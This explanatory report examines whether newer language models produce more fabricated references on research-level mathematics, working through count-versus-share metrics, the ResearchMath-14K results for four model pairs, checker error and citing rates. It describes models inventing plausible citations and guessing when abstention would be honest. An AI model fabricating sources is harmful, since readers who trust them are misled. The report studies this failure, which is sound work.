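# Do newer language models get facts and references wrong more often on hard research questions while their benchmark scores rise?

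## What is being claimed, and what would count as getting worse

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes more text. In pretraining, its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until it predicts well which word or fragment of a word comes next. In post-training, they train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Companies periodically release models with new data, a new size or a new post-training recipe, and these successive releases are called generations. DeepSeek R1, from 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from 2026, are an older and a newer generation from the same Chinese company. Two models from different generations of one developer's model family form a matched pair when they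 answer the same questions.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. This reasoning trace is often far longer than the answer. Depending on the product, users see all of it, a summary, or none of it.

Models also differ in whether they can look things up. A closed-book model relies on its parameters alone, while a model with a search tool can fetch a web page and copy a title from it. But a model with search may still rely on memory. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for a full bibliography entry for each. The share of correct details was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. Rao and Callison-Burch interpret this as a sign that models rely on memory even when they can search,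 but they also note that search engines are slow to index new papers, which would explain some of the drop.

### How likely text becomes a paper that does not exist

References have a regular form: one or two surnames, a title built from the field's vocabulary, a journal and a year. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly has learned that form thoroughly. It has also learned which surnames go with which subjects, so in an argument about prime numbers, it will tend to continue "this follows from a result of" with the name of a number theorist. But which number theorist published which theorem in which year is an isolated fact rather than a pattern, and training may not have left a usable record of it in the parameters. If it didn't, the most likely continuation still looks like a reference, and the model may well write one.

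In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's 2001 doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a thesis on boosting and online algorithms from 2002, DeepSeek one on algebraic methods from 2005, and Llama one on learning and playing games from 2007. All three titles are believable for a machine learning dissertation, but none is correct.

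Kalai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose someone uses a model to sort statements into valid and invalid by how probable the model makes them. Generating only valid statements is in a sense harder, because the model has to sort correctly every statement it might produce. They show that a pretrained model's error rate when generating statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when sorting them. Spelling follows rules, so a model can learn to sort spellings well and seldom misspells. Birthdays follow no rules, and if a fifth of those in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. An obscure paper that the training text mentions only once is much like one of those birthdays. However, the bound applies to models before post-training, which can teach a model to withhold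 an answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals that track whether a model can recall facts about a named person or thing. A model can use such signals to hold back an answer. Research at the AI company Anthropic, described in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, suggests how this can fail. The model declines to answer by default, but a familiar name switches that default off, even if the model lacks the particular fact. If the same holds for references, a model may give a wrong one when it recognizes a well-known mathematician's name but only partly remembers the paper.

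### Rising scores, and the finding that raised the question

Language models have long invented references, and one might expect them to do so less as they improve. Measured by benchmarks, the usual yardstick, they have improved very fast. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The research organisation Epoch AI built one called FrontierMath Tier 4 to be among the hardest in mathematics. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems, each of which condenses some weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement by its developer, OpenAI.

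Those two figures come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7, leaving 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The revision cannot account for the rise. At launch, all the models tried had solved three problems between them. Even if they were also credited with all 12 corrected problems, they would have only 15 of 43, about 35%.

The scoring rule gives one point for a correct final answer and zero for anything else. A model could therefore invent a paper at every step of its reasoning and still earn the point if its final answer was correct.

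In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested four matched pairs of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on research-level mathematics questions, which often have no known answer. The models had no internet access. In every pair, the newer model produced more fake references per response than the older one.

### What to count, and what to divide by

A reference mention is any place where a model names a paper, book, website or other source. A fabricated reference, or fake, is a mention of a source that nobody can find to exist. Take a batch of N responses containing M mentions in all, of which F are fake. Then M/N is the number of mentions per response, F/N is the number of fakes per response, and F/M is the fake share. The three fit together by simple cancellation:

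F/N = (M/N) × (F/M)

fakes per response = mentions per response × fake share

Multiplying the average number of references per response by the fake share gives the exact average number of fakes per response only if the share is calculated from the pooled totals. Suppose one response has a single reference, which is fake, and another has nine, all real. The pooled fake share is 1 in 10 and the responses average five references, so multiplying gives the correct average of half a fake per response. Averaging the two responses' own shares, 100% and 0%, gives 50%, which would imply two and a half fakes per response, five times too many.

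An invented pair of models shows how far the measures can pull apart.

| Per response | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference mentions | 10 | 50 |
| Fakes | 2 | 5 |
| Fake share | 20% | 10% |
| Real references | 8 | 45 |

The newer model produces more fakes even though a smaller share of its mentions are fake. It makes five times as many mentions as the older model, and the fake share fell from 20% to 10%, so the number of fakes rose from two to five. To keep that number at two, the newer model would have had to cut its fake share to 4%.

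Which model is better depends on how a person uses the list. With the newer model, someone who looks up one reference is half as likely to find that it doesn't exist. Someone looking for leads gets 45 real references instead of 8, but has to check 50 to find them. An author who pastes the whole list into a manuscript unchecked, however, would cite five nonexistent papers instead of two.

That last user might care most about another measure, the share of responses with at least one fake reference. If fakes fell at random among references, 89% of the older model's responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰), as would 99.5% of the newer model's (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). In practice, fakes probably cluster in certain responses, which would lower both figures. The measure also approaches 100% for any model that cites a lot, and it counts a response with one fake among fifty references the same as a response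 with a dozen. Still, of the four measures, it is the closest to a question people ask, which is whether they can use a response as it stands.

Count and share also diverge in real data. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links that ten AI systems supplied on 100 research queries. They classed a link as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, held no copy of it from any date. OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, gave 4,121 links, of which 3.5% were hallucinated. A lighter search model from the same company gave 387, of which 8.8% were hallucinated. The agent therefore gave about 1.4 hallucinated links per query and the lighter model 0.3, a roughly fourfold difference, even though the agent's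 hallucinated share was less than half as large.

Both of those systems could search, and neither is the other's successor, so comparing them doesn't show a trend over time. Systems that cite more also don't always have a lower share of hallucinated links. Google's deep research agent gave 113.1 links per query, of which 13.3%, or about 15, were hallucinated. Both the share and the number were worse than for Google's lighter search models. Rao and colleagues conclude that the number of citations is not a proxy for their quality.

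### Cases that strain the definitions

A model that never names a source has zero fakes per response, a perfect score by that count, even though it gives the reader no sources. Its fake share is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. The share is also unreliable when a model names very few sources. If an older model mentions 20 sources across an entire test and two are fake, its fake share is 10%, but two more fakes among those 20 would have doubled it. A rise in share measured from such a small base should have wide error bars, and it helps to check how many references a percentage is based on before comparing it with another.

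Abstention, meaning declining to answer or saying "I don't know", causes the same problem for accuracy in general. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless. Under one-or-zero scoring like FrontierMath's, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. Some testers have started to change this. First Proof (2026), a nonprofit project that sets AI systems research problems in mathematics, introduced negative scores in its October 2026 round so that submitting nothing would score higher than submitting a wrong proof. Any comparison of two model generations has to show how often each one abstained, because an increase in errors may only mean that the newer model tries more questions.

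Published definitions differ on whether citing a real paper with the wrong year counts as a hallucination. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check references, counts a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all of its essential fields, which it lists as title, authors, link, venue and year. Taken literally, that includes a wrong year, though *CiteAudit* also sets aside minor formatting slips. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of 100 fabricated citations at the AI conference NeurIPS, bases the distinction on whether a reader can still identify the source. A reader can still find the paper if "Smith" is misspelled "Smtih", but not if the title is invented. Under this definition, a wrong year would normally count as a harmless error.

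References with the wrong authors are harder to classify. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which searched the computing-education literature for bad references, gives an example in which the title and conference are real but every author is wrong. It classed this as one of 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. That seems right as a judgement about where the reference came from, because a careless copyist seldom replaces a whole list of authors. It seems less clearly right as a judgement about harm, because a reader could quickly find the paper by its title, although the reference still credits people who had nothing to do with the work.

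Son and colleagues used an AI agent to decide whether each reference was fake, and required it to search the web first. They told it to count a reference as fake if it was probably "fabricated, nonexistent, or materially mismatched", and to count doubtful cases as not fake. Under that rule, a reference with only the year wrong would probably not count as fake, but a real title with the wrong author might. Counting doubtful cases as not fake should lower the counts somewhat for both older and newer models.

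The rule for counting errors can change the measured error rate a great deal. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, 83.6% of individual details were correct, but only 50.9% of entries were correct in all nine scored fields, which included volume and page numbers. All the papers were real, and the models were given their titles. A rule requiring every field to be correct would therefore fail nearly half of these entries, while a rule requiring only that the paper exist would fail far fewer. Rao and Callison-Burch found that earlier studies reported hallucination rates from 14% to 95%, and they say such studies are hard to compare partly because their definitions differ. The sensible course is to count a wrong year as an error in a real reference, reserve "fabricated" for sources that do not exist, and above all apply the same rule to the older and newer models, since percentages produced under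 different rules cannot show whether models have improved.

None of the four measures detects a real paper that does not support the statement it is attached to. Son and colleagues checked only whether a source exists. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* describes the first function of a citation as showing that earlier work exists and contains what the citing author attributes to it. A model could reduce its fake share to zero by attaching real but irrelevant papers to everything it writes, and readers would arguably be worse off, because an irrelevant paper takes longer to detect than a missing one. The fake share is best treated as a lower bound on the proportion of bad references. Finding the full proportion requires opening and reading each source, which takes much more work than a web search.

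A model can invent a reference in its reasoning trace and leave it out of its final answer. Son and colleagues counted references in traces but describe the result as the number of fabrications a user meets per response, which is true only for users who read the trace. Someone who reads only the answer is unaffected by such a reference unless it led the argument astray. For a developer who trains another model on the traces, as Son and colleagues were doing, every fake matters. If newer models write longer traces, they also have more room for references of every kind, and a trace that mentions the same invented paper three times adds three to the count unless the counter merges repeats. Evidence about fakes per trace doesn't settle the number of fakes per final answer, or the reverse.

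### The count, share and general claims

People who say newer models "make up more references" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The count claim is that newer models produce more fabricated references per response. Testing it requires matched pairs of older and newer models, with the same questions, instructions and tools for both and one checker for all the output. The pairs must come from several developers, since a single pair might reflect one company's training choices. The models must also be free to decide how much to cite. If an experimenter demands exactly ten references, the count of fabricated references is ten times the fabricated share, so it can rise only if the share does. Such an experiment can show how reliable each model is when it has to name sources, but it cannot show whether newer models include more fabricated references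 when nobody has asked for any references.

The share claim is that newer models fabricate a larger fraction of their references. This is closer to what most people mean by reliability, and testing it requires a decent number of references from both models. A model that names five times as many papers will exhaust the famous ones and move on to obscure ones, which are harder for it to recall and for a checker to find. Its share of fabricated references could therefore rise even if it had become better at recalling any given paper. Some references counted as fabricated might also be real papers that search engines index badly, so the share claim depends more than the count claim on the quality of the checking.

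The number of fake references per response and the share of references that are fake can move in opposite directions. In the invented example, the count rose while the share fell. If a newer model instead gave 10 references per response rather than 50, and the fake share rose from 10% to 30%, the count would fall from five to three. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only one of the two numbers.

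By far the broadest claim is that newer models are less factually accurate overall on hard research questions. Counts of references cannot establish this. Testing it requires questions with known answers, or experts to grade each response, and separate figures for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose that out of 100 questions an older model gets 30 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 50, while its successor gets 60 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Accuracy has doubled, and wrong answers have risen from 20% to 30% of all questions. As a share of the questions each model attempted, wrong answers have fallen from 40% to 33%. As a share of the questions each model failed to get right, they have risen from 29% to 75%. Writers could call any of these three measures a hallucination rate, so they could truthfully report that the rate had risen or fallen.

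A model can do better on facts than on sources even within the same set of responses. First Proof had thirty expert reviewers grade solutions to ten research problems for correctness and, separately, for attribution, meaning credit to the existing work a solution relies on. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but the reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of its solutions. They also noted that frontier models cite the literature substantially better than before. A solution can fail the attribution standard by omitting credit as well as by inventing a source, so the score of four out of ten doesn't measure fabrication.

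## Four older and newer model pairs on open problems in mathematics

The main evidence that newer models produce more fake references comes from Son and colleagues. They assembled ResearchMath-14K, a collection of 14,056 research-level mathematics problems, to find out whether models could learn from attempts at problems that mostly have no known answer. They found the increase when they also examined how eight existing models behaved on such problems.

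### The problems

AI agents collected the problems. The first agent took one source at a time, such as a preprint, a workshop's problem sheet or a thread on the mathematics forum MathOverflow, and listed every open question it could find. It had to support each question with a verbatim quotation and rewrite it so that someone who had never seen the source could understand it. A second agent reread the source and made the wording more precise. It was told to leave out links and citations, so the finished problems give a model few references to copy.

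Most of these problems are much narrower than the famous unsolved ones. One asks for a proof that the equation y² = −3x⁶ − x⁵ + 2x⁴ + 2x² − 3x − 3 has no solution in fractions. Number theorists can already prove this if they assume part of the unproved Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, but the problem asks for a proof without that assumption. Few papers are directly relevant to a question like this, so a model that cites support for a step has to recall obscure work.

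The collection includes some problems that a source marked as solved, which the extractor kept and labelled. Some problem statements are also incomplete. Son and colleagues had an AI agent audit 500 problems, and it judged 94.2% to be understandable on their own, up from 67.2% before the rewriting. One problem that failed, about random graphs, uses a procedure from the mathematician Meshulam without fully defining it. A model can answer that question only by recalling Meshulam's work, so gaps like this may lead to some extra citations, though presumably from older and newer models alike.

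### The models and the prompt

The eight models come from three Chinese developers. DeepSeek's pair is R1 and V4-Pro, and Moonshot AI's is Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.6. Alibaba has a smaller pair, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.5-35B, and a larger pair, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. The older models date from 2025 and the newer ones from 2026. Son and colleagues collected 90 reasoning traces from each model, 720 in all.

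Their prompt for generating responses was "Solve the following problem", followed by the problem. It didn't mention references, and the models had no internet access, so any references they gave were unrequested and came from memory. This setup is suitable for testing the count claim.

### From a trace to a count of fakes

Counting took two steps. In the first, a language model read each trace block by block and copied verbatim every phrase that referred to an outside source. The instructions gave "according to Wikipedia" as an example. Sources included papers, books, websites and named authors cited as support, but not the names of standard theorems, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

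In the second step, a search agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, received each phrase, the problem, and the block the phrase came from. If the block was shorter than 200 characters, the agent also received some of the surrounding reasoning. It then searched the web and answered "true" if the phrase was a fake reference and "false" otherwise, including when the first model had mistakenly copied a phrase that wasn't a reference.

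These mistaken phrases apparently stay in the total number of mentions, which lowers the share of fakes. Vague mentions lower it too, since "according to Wikipedia" can hardly be fake. The definition of a mention is broad, as the first step found at least one in 629 of the 720 traces, whereas a simple search for words such as "paper", "book" and "arxiv" found a match in only 482. Checking only the specific papers and books that the models named would probably give a larger share of fakes than Son and colleagues found.

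Some of the rise in fakes may also come from counting the same fake more than once, because the published instructions treat each block separately and include no step for merging duplicates.

The agent counted "materially mismatched" references as fake and could see the passage around each one, so it may have marked some real papers as fake because the model misdescribed them in its trace. Son and colleagues report that most fakes were invented titles and author attributions, and the examples they print look entirely invented. One is "J. Winkelmann, On the holomorphic equivalence of the Koras–Russell cubic", which has a believable author and title and names a real mathematical object.

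### The results for each pair

The agent judged 3,492 of the 19,864 mentions it examined (17.6%) to be fake. At least one fake appeared in 389 traces (54.0%), which averaged nine fakes each. The table gives each pair's figures over 90 traces per model, with the older model's figure before the arrow.

| Older → newer model | Fake share | Mentions per trace | Fakes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 10.2% → 20.1% | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 |
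| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 5.3% → 13.8% | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking → Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.5% → 21.0% | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B → Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22.2% → 14.7% | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 |

Within each pair, the number of fakes changes with the number of mentions and the fake share. The last column of the next table gives the number of fakes the newer model would have produced with its own number of mentions and the older model's fake share.

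| Pair | Change in mentions | Change in fake share | Change in fakes | Newer model's fakes per trace | Same, at the older model's fake share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | ×11.8 | ×2.0 | ×23 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| Kimi | ×32 | ×2.6 | ×83 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| Smaller Qwen | ×5.6 | ×0.97 | ×5.5 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Larger Qwen | ×1.6 | ×0.66 | ×1.07 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The number of fake references per trace rose from 0.5 in DeepSeek's R1 to 11.6 in V4-Pro. Citing more often would alone have raised it to 5.9, but the share of references that were fake also doubled. V4-Pro also supplied far more usable references, with about 46 mentions per trace that passed the check, against about four in R1.

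The Kimi pair has the same pattern, but the size of the change is very uncertain. K2 averaged 0.1 fakes per trace, a rounded figure that could mean anywhere from 5 to 13 fakes across its 90 traces, or a fake share of 3% to 8%. K2.6 produced roughly 750 fakes on the same number of traces, so fakes clearly rose, but the 83-fold increase is only a rough estimate and the true figure could be anywhere from 57-fold to 150-fold.

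In the smaller Qwen pair, Qwen3.5-35B gives more than five times as many fake references as Qwen3-30B because it names more than five times as many sources. The share of references that are fake is about the same for both models.

In the larger Qwen pair, Qwen3.5-397B mentions 61% more sources than its predecessor, but the share that are fake is a third lower. These changes nearly cancel, so fakes per trace rise only from 4.5 to 4.8, or from about 405 to about 432 over all 90 traces. Son and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these counts. If fakes occurred independently of one another, chance alone would typically make two such totals differ by about 29, more than the actual difference of 27.

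Fakes also cluster in certain traces, which makes the real margin of error even wider. If each model's fakes had been spread at random across its traces, about 78% of all traces would have contained at least one, but only 54% did. The average number of fakes grows in every pair, as Son and colleagues write, but for the larger Qwen pair the evidence is equally compatible with no change. The other three rises are too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

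The count claim therefore has strong support in three of the four pairs, and those three include all three developers. Because the fakes are bunched, the counts don't show whether a newer model's trace is more likely than an older one's to contain at least one fake. The 54% figure doesn't show this either, since it covers all eight models together.

### Two averages that move in opposite directions

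Evidence for the share claim is weaker, and a reader can get either answer from the same table by choosing how to average.

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| All mentions pooled | 19.3% | 17.3% |
| Plain average of the four fake shares | 14.8% | 17.4% |

Pooling all mentions from a generation weights each model by how much it cites. Qwen3-235B supplies 60% of the older models' mentions and has the highest fake share of all eight models, so the pooled figure for the older generation mostly reflects Qwen. R1 and K2, the two older models with low fake shares, cite very little and together supply only 20% of the mentions. Among the newer models, DeepSeek and Kimi together supply 63%.

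If each older model kept its fake share but accounted for the same proportion of the pool as its successor, the older generation's pooled share would drop from 19.3% to 12.9%. The newer generation's 17.3% would then be a rise instead of a fall. If the newer models instead had their predecessors' proportions, the pooled share would fall between generations from 19.3% to 16.6%. The pooled numbers are therefore weak evidence of whether a typical model became less reliable.

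The plain average suits that question better because it gives each model equal weight, but this means K2's share, which comes from about nine fakes, counts as much as K2.6's, which comes from about 750. The average rise of 2.6 percentage points also depends heavily on which pairs are included. It shrinks to 0.2 points without the DeepSeek pair and to 0.6 without the Kimi pair.

The share of references that were fabricated roughly doubled for DeepSeek, rose from a very low level for Kimi, stayed flat for the smaller Qwen pair and fell by a third for the larger one. The newer models are also closer together, ranging from 14% to 21%, compared with 5% to 22% for the older models. This looks more like developers reaching similar rates from different starting points than a general worsening. Four pairs are too few to establish that, and they do not show that newer models fabricate a larger share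 of their references.

Son and colleagues seem to have moved towards this view. An earlier version of their paper concluded that "factuality on research-level prompts is moving backward". But in that version's totals, mentions had grown 5.6-fold and fakes only 5.0-fold, so the pooled share of fakes had fallen. The revised version drops the sentence, adds the fake share for each model and calls the picture for individual pairs "more nuanced". They now say that the consistent rise is in users' exposure to fabricated references.

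### How much the checker's mistakes could matter

Everything in the table depends on the search agent's verdicts, and Son and colleagues do not report how often it was wrong. The most worrying mistake is labelling a real source fake. Web searches can easily miss the lecture notes, theses, unpublished manuscripts and offline journals that mathematicians cite. The instruction to count doubtful cases as not fake helps, but the agent may still label a 1970s conference volume fake, rather than doubtful, if it finds no trace of it.

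A little algebra shows which results such mistakes could overturn. Let M be the mentions per trace, F the fakes that the agent reported and T the true number of fakes. Suppose the agent catches every true fake but also wrongly flags a fraction e of the genuine mentions. Then

F = T + e(M − T), which gives T = (F − eM) / (1 − e).

If e is 5% for every model, the corrected number of fakes per trace is 0.3 for R1 and 9.2 for V4-Pro, so the DeepSeek pair still shows a large rise. The corrected figures are close to zero and 5.6 for Kimi, and 1.1 and 6.2 for the smaller Qwen pair. But in the larger Qwen pair, the older model now has more fakes than the newer one, 3.7 compared with 3.3. An error rate of about 2.4% is enough to remove that pair's increase, because the agent has more real sources to misjudge when a model cites more.

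The agent may also make more mistakes when checking the newer models' references, since a model that names 58 sources in a trace presumably includes more obscure ones than a model that names five. But it is hard to believe that this explains the whole rise in DeepSeek's count, because 11.1 of V4-Pro's 11.6 fakes per trace would have to be real papers that the agent failed to find.

The rise in DeepSeek's fake share is easier to attribute to errors by the agent. It would disappear if the agent had wrongly flagged 11% of V4-Pro's genuine mentions and none of R1's. For Kimi, the figure is 9%. Errors of that size are possible in specialised mathematics, and a hand check of a few hundred verdicts from each generation would show whether the agent made them.

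The agent surely also misses some fakes, since doubtful cases count as real. If it misses the same proportion for every model, all the counts are too low by the same factor and the comparisons within each pair still hold.

### Mathematics, abstention and final answers

Son and colleagues write that models invent references to support wrong statements and make a result sound correct. This may well happen, but the eight-model comparison doesn't directly test it, because they did not grade the mathematics. The agent never judged whether the statement beside a fake reference was wrong, and a trace can contain a sound argument with a made-up citation for a true lemma.

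Elsewhere in the paper, two AI judges assessed the mathematical reasoning in 1,000 traces sampled from the training data. Claude Fable 5.1 rated the approach correct in 4.3% of the traces it could assess, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.7%. Research-level problems are evidently very hard for the models that wrote those traces. However, the figures don't compare older models with newer ones, and the traces came from a different prompt that pushed the model to commit to an answer.

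The earlier version of the paper included one measure of how the eight models reasoned. GPT-5.5 looked for traces that broke a problem into explicit intermediate results and then used those results. It found three among the older models' 360 traces and eight among the newer models' 360. The difference slightly favours the newer models, but the counts are too low to support a conclusion.

Older models could also have distorted the comparison by giving up early on problems they couldn't solve, which would have left them fewer occasions to cite anything. Son and colleagues found phrases such as "I'm stuck", "dead end" and "cannot solve" in 125 of the 720 traces (17.4%). These phrases are a crude sign of giving up, since a model can reach a dead end and carry on. The figure also pools all eight models, so it doesn't show whether the newer ones persist more.

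They ran a similar search for phrases that stand in for a proof, including "clearly", "well-known" and "I recall", and found at least one in 94.0% of traces. An older model that writes "it is well known that" and a newer one that writes "by a theorem of Winkelmann" may be making the same unsupported claim, but only the newer model's version can add to the count of fake references. Part of the rise could therefore reflect a change in how models present unsupported claims rather than how many they make. Naming a false source is arguably worse because it sends the reader looking for something that does not exist, though unlike "well known", it gives the reader something to check.

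Son and colleagues do not report how many of the fake sources reach the final answers or how long the eight models' traces are. DeepSeek V4-Pro mentions 11.8 times as many sources as R1, but if its traces were also 11.8 times as long, it would mention no more sources per word than R1. A person reading the whole trace would meet the same number of fakes either way, but the explanation would differ, and a count of sources per thousand words would distinguish longer traces from denser citation.

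### Other differences within the pairs

The models in a pair differ in more than age, most obviously in size. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to DeepSeek's model card (2026). R1 was an offshoot of DeepSeek-V3, for which *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated) gives 671 billion, so V4-Pro is about 2.4 times as large. The larger Qwen model grew from 235 billion parameters to 397 billion, but the number it uses for each word fragment fell from 22 billion to 17 billion.

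Model size doesn't explain the pattern well. The newer model is much bigger in both the DeepSeek pair and the larger Qwen pair, but the fake share rose in the DeepSeek pair and fell in the Qwen pair. Both Kimi models have a trillion parameters, with 32 billion in use at a time, yet that pair shows the largest jump in mentions.

The Kimi models probably differ in how they reason, however. Son and colleagues label the older one simply "Kimi K2". Moonshot AI's announcement page, *Kimi K2*, describes the version meant for general chat as "a reflex-grade model without long thinking". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* presents a separate model that reasons at length, which is not among the eight models Son and colleagues list. The newer model, K2.6, has both an instant mode and a thinking mode that produces reasoning traces, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry *Kimi K2.6*. Doubleword, a company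 that offers the model, gives thinking as the default on its own *Kimi K2.6* page.

If Son and colleagues used the standard chat version of K2 and the default settings of K2.6, they compared a model that answers more or less directly with one that writes out long reasoning first. K2's "trace" would then be little more than its answer, and some of the rise from 1.9 to 60.0 mentions would come from extended reasoning, which a user can turn on or off within a single model. The Kimi pair therefore deserves less weight. Without it, the DeepSeek pair and the smaller Qwen pair still show large rises in the count, but only the DeepSeek pair shows a higher fake share, so the claim about share depends more on the Kimi pair.

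The DeepSeek comparison has a milder version of the same problem. R1 and V4-Pro both reason before answering, but V4-Pro has three settings, from quick replies without thinking to what DeepSeek calls "extended reasoning at maximum capacity". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, attributes the top setting's results on reasoning benchmarks to longer reasoning. Son and colleagues' table does not specify a setting, and a higher one would probably produce longer traces with more room for references. Running V4-Pro on the same problems at each setting would show how much of the increase comes from reasoning effort rather than from the new generation.

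Son and colleagues suggest that newer models learned to cite during training with search tools. They call this a hypothesis because their study doesn't separate the effect of that training from changes in scale, data or post-training recipe. They don't consider citing a fault in itself, since mathematicians do it too, and say it would worry them less if the models' references were sound.

The result may not hold for closed models, because all eight models tested are open-weight and none comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro, at its highest setting, about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. That short a lag does not suggest that closed models are a wholly different kind of system, but they may have been trained differently on when to cite and when to hold back. Applying the same two-step check to an older and a newer closed model would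 be an inexpensive way to test whether the result holds for them, provided the developer lets outsiders see the full reasoning trace.

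## Do models cite more because questions are harder?

To see whether models cite heavily only on ResearchMath-14K, Son and colleagues gave the same eight models four other sets of mathematics problems. They searched the traces for citation-like words, such as "paper", "book" or "Wikipedia", but didn't check references on these sets. The citing rate is the share of traces with at least one citation-like word.

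The problems in ResearchMath-14K are research-level, and an AI agent rewrote them. Either property might encourage models to cite. Mathematicians wrote the research-level questions in Leipzig Tier-4 and Soohak themselves, so comparing them with ResearchMath-14K tests whether the rewriting matters. When Soohak appeared in May 2026, the best model averaged 30.4% on its 340 Challenge questions, and the best open-weight model averaged 13.9% (*Soohak*, 2026). Son and colleagues used 86 Challenge questions of graduate level or above.

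They chose two easier sets of 90 problems each to test the effect of difficulty. The first contains mathematical questions from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a checked and revised version of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is a collection of 2,500 questions written by experts. The second comes from the 2024 to 2026 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students.

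| Problem set | Traces with a citation-like word | Citing rate | Newer models' rate minus older models' |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchMath-14K | 482 of 720 | 66.9% | 30 to 80 points |
| Leipzig Tier-4 | 461 of 720 | 64.0% | 30 to 80 points |
| Soohak | 443 of 688 | 64.4% | 30 to 80 points |
| HLE-Verified | 272 of 720 | 37.8% | smaller |
| AIME | 72 of 720 | 10.0% | near zero |

The rewriting evidently matters little, since the three research-level sets have almost the same rate.

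The table also implies that older models cite more often on research-level problems than on AIME, though the increase is larger for newer models. Both generations' rates are near 10% on AIME. On ResearchMath-14K, four older and four newer models contributed equally to the 66.9% rate, so it is midway between the two generations' averages. If the newer models' average is at least 30 points higher than the older models', it must be at least 82%, and the older average at most 52%. The older average must also be at least 34%, because the newer one can't exceed 100%.

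Harder questions alone cannot explain the gap between generations, because both models in a pair answered the same questions. Something about research-level questions must increase citing more in newer models than in older ones.

### Four things that "harder" might mean

Son and colleagues suggest that newer models cite so much because of the questions' "academic level". That phrase could mean several features that usually occur together in research mathematics, and each might encourage citing for a different reason.

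- **Long reasoning.** A longer trace has more room for references of every kind.
- **Specialised knowledge.** A step may depend on a result that appears in only a few papers, and a model may name one of them.
- **Academic wording.** A problem that reads like the introduction to a paper may lead a model to continue in the same style, with citations.
- **No known answer.** A model that can't solve a problem may describe what others have tried.

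Comparing ResearchMath-14K with AIME can't separate these four factors, because the two sets differ in all of them. When Son and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare problems in pairs, it rated ResearchMath-14K well above HLE-Verified, AIME and two other sets for amount of calculation, knowledge required and novelty of ideas. The lead was about 400 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about ten comparisons in eleven.

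### Long reasoning

A separate test of response length can be used to check the first explanation. Son and colleagues chose 86 problems from each of several sets so that the problem statements were about equally long, with a median of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words). DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, then solved the problems at high reasoning effort.

V4-Pro wrote an average of 32,778 tokens on HLE-Verified and 21,439 on ResearchMath-14K, yet it cited far less often on HLE-Verified. GLM-5.2 wrote more on ResearchMath-14K (27,747 tokens) than on HLE-Verified (22,779), but this 22% difference in length is too small to explain the rise in its citing rate from 37.8% on HLE-Verified to 66.9% on ResearchMath-14K.

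To estimate roughly how much response length could explain, suppose that every stretch of text is equally likely to contain a citation-like word, whatever the question. On AIME, 90% of responses contain no such word. V4-Pro's responses are about 4.5 times as long on HLE-Verified as on AIME, so length alone would predict a citing rate of 1 − 0.9⁴·⁵, or 38%, on HLE-Verified.

| Problem set | V4-Pro's average length | GLM-5.2's average length | Rate predicted from length | Actual rate |
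|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 7,233 | 6,200 | starting point | 10.0% |
| HLE-Verified | 32,778 | 22,779 | 32% to 38% | 37.8% |
| ResearchMath-14K | 21,439 | 27,747 | 27% to 38% | 66.9% |

Length could therefore account for most or all of the difference between AIME and HLE-Verified, but it leaves about 30 points unexplained on ResearchMath-14K. Responses there would have to be more than ten times as long as on AIME to reach 66.9% through length alone. V4-Pro's were 3.0 times as long, and GLM-5.2's were 4.5 times as long.

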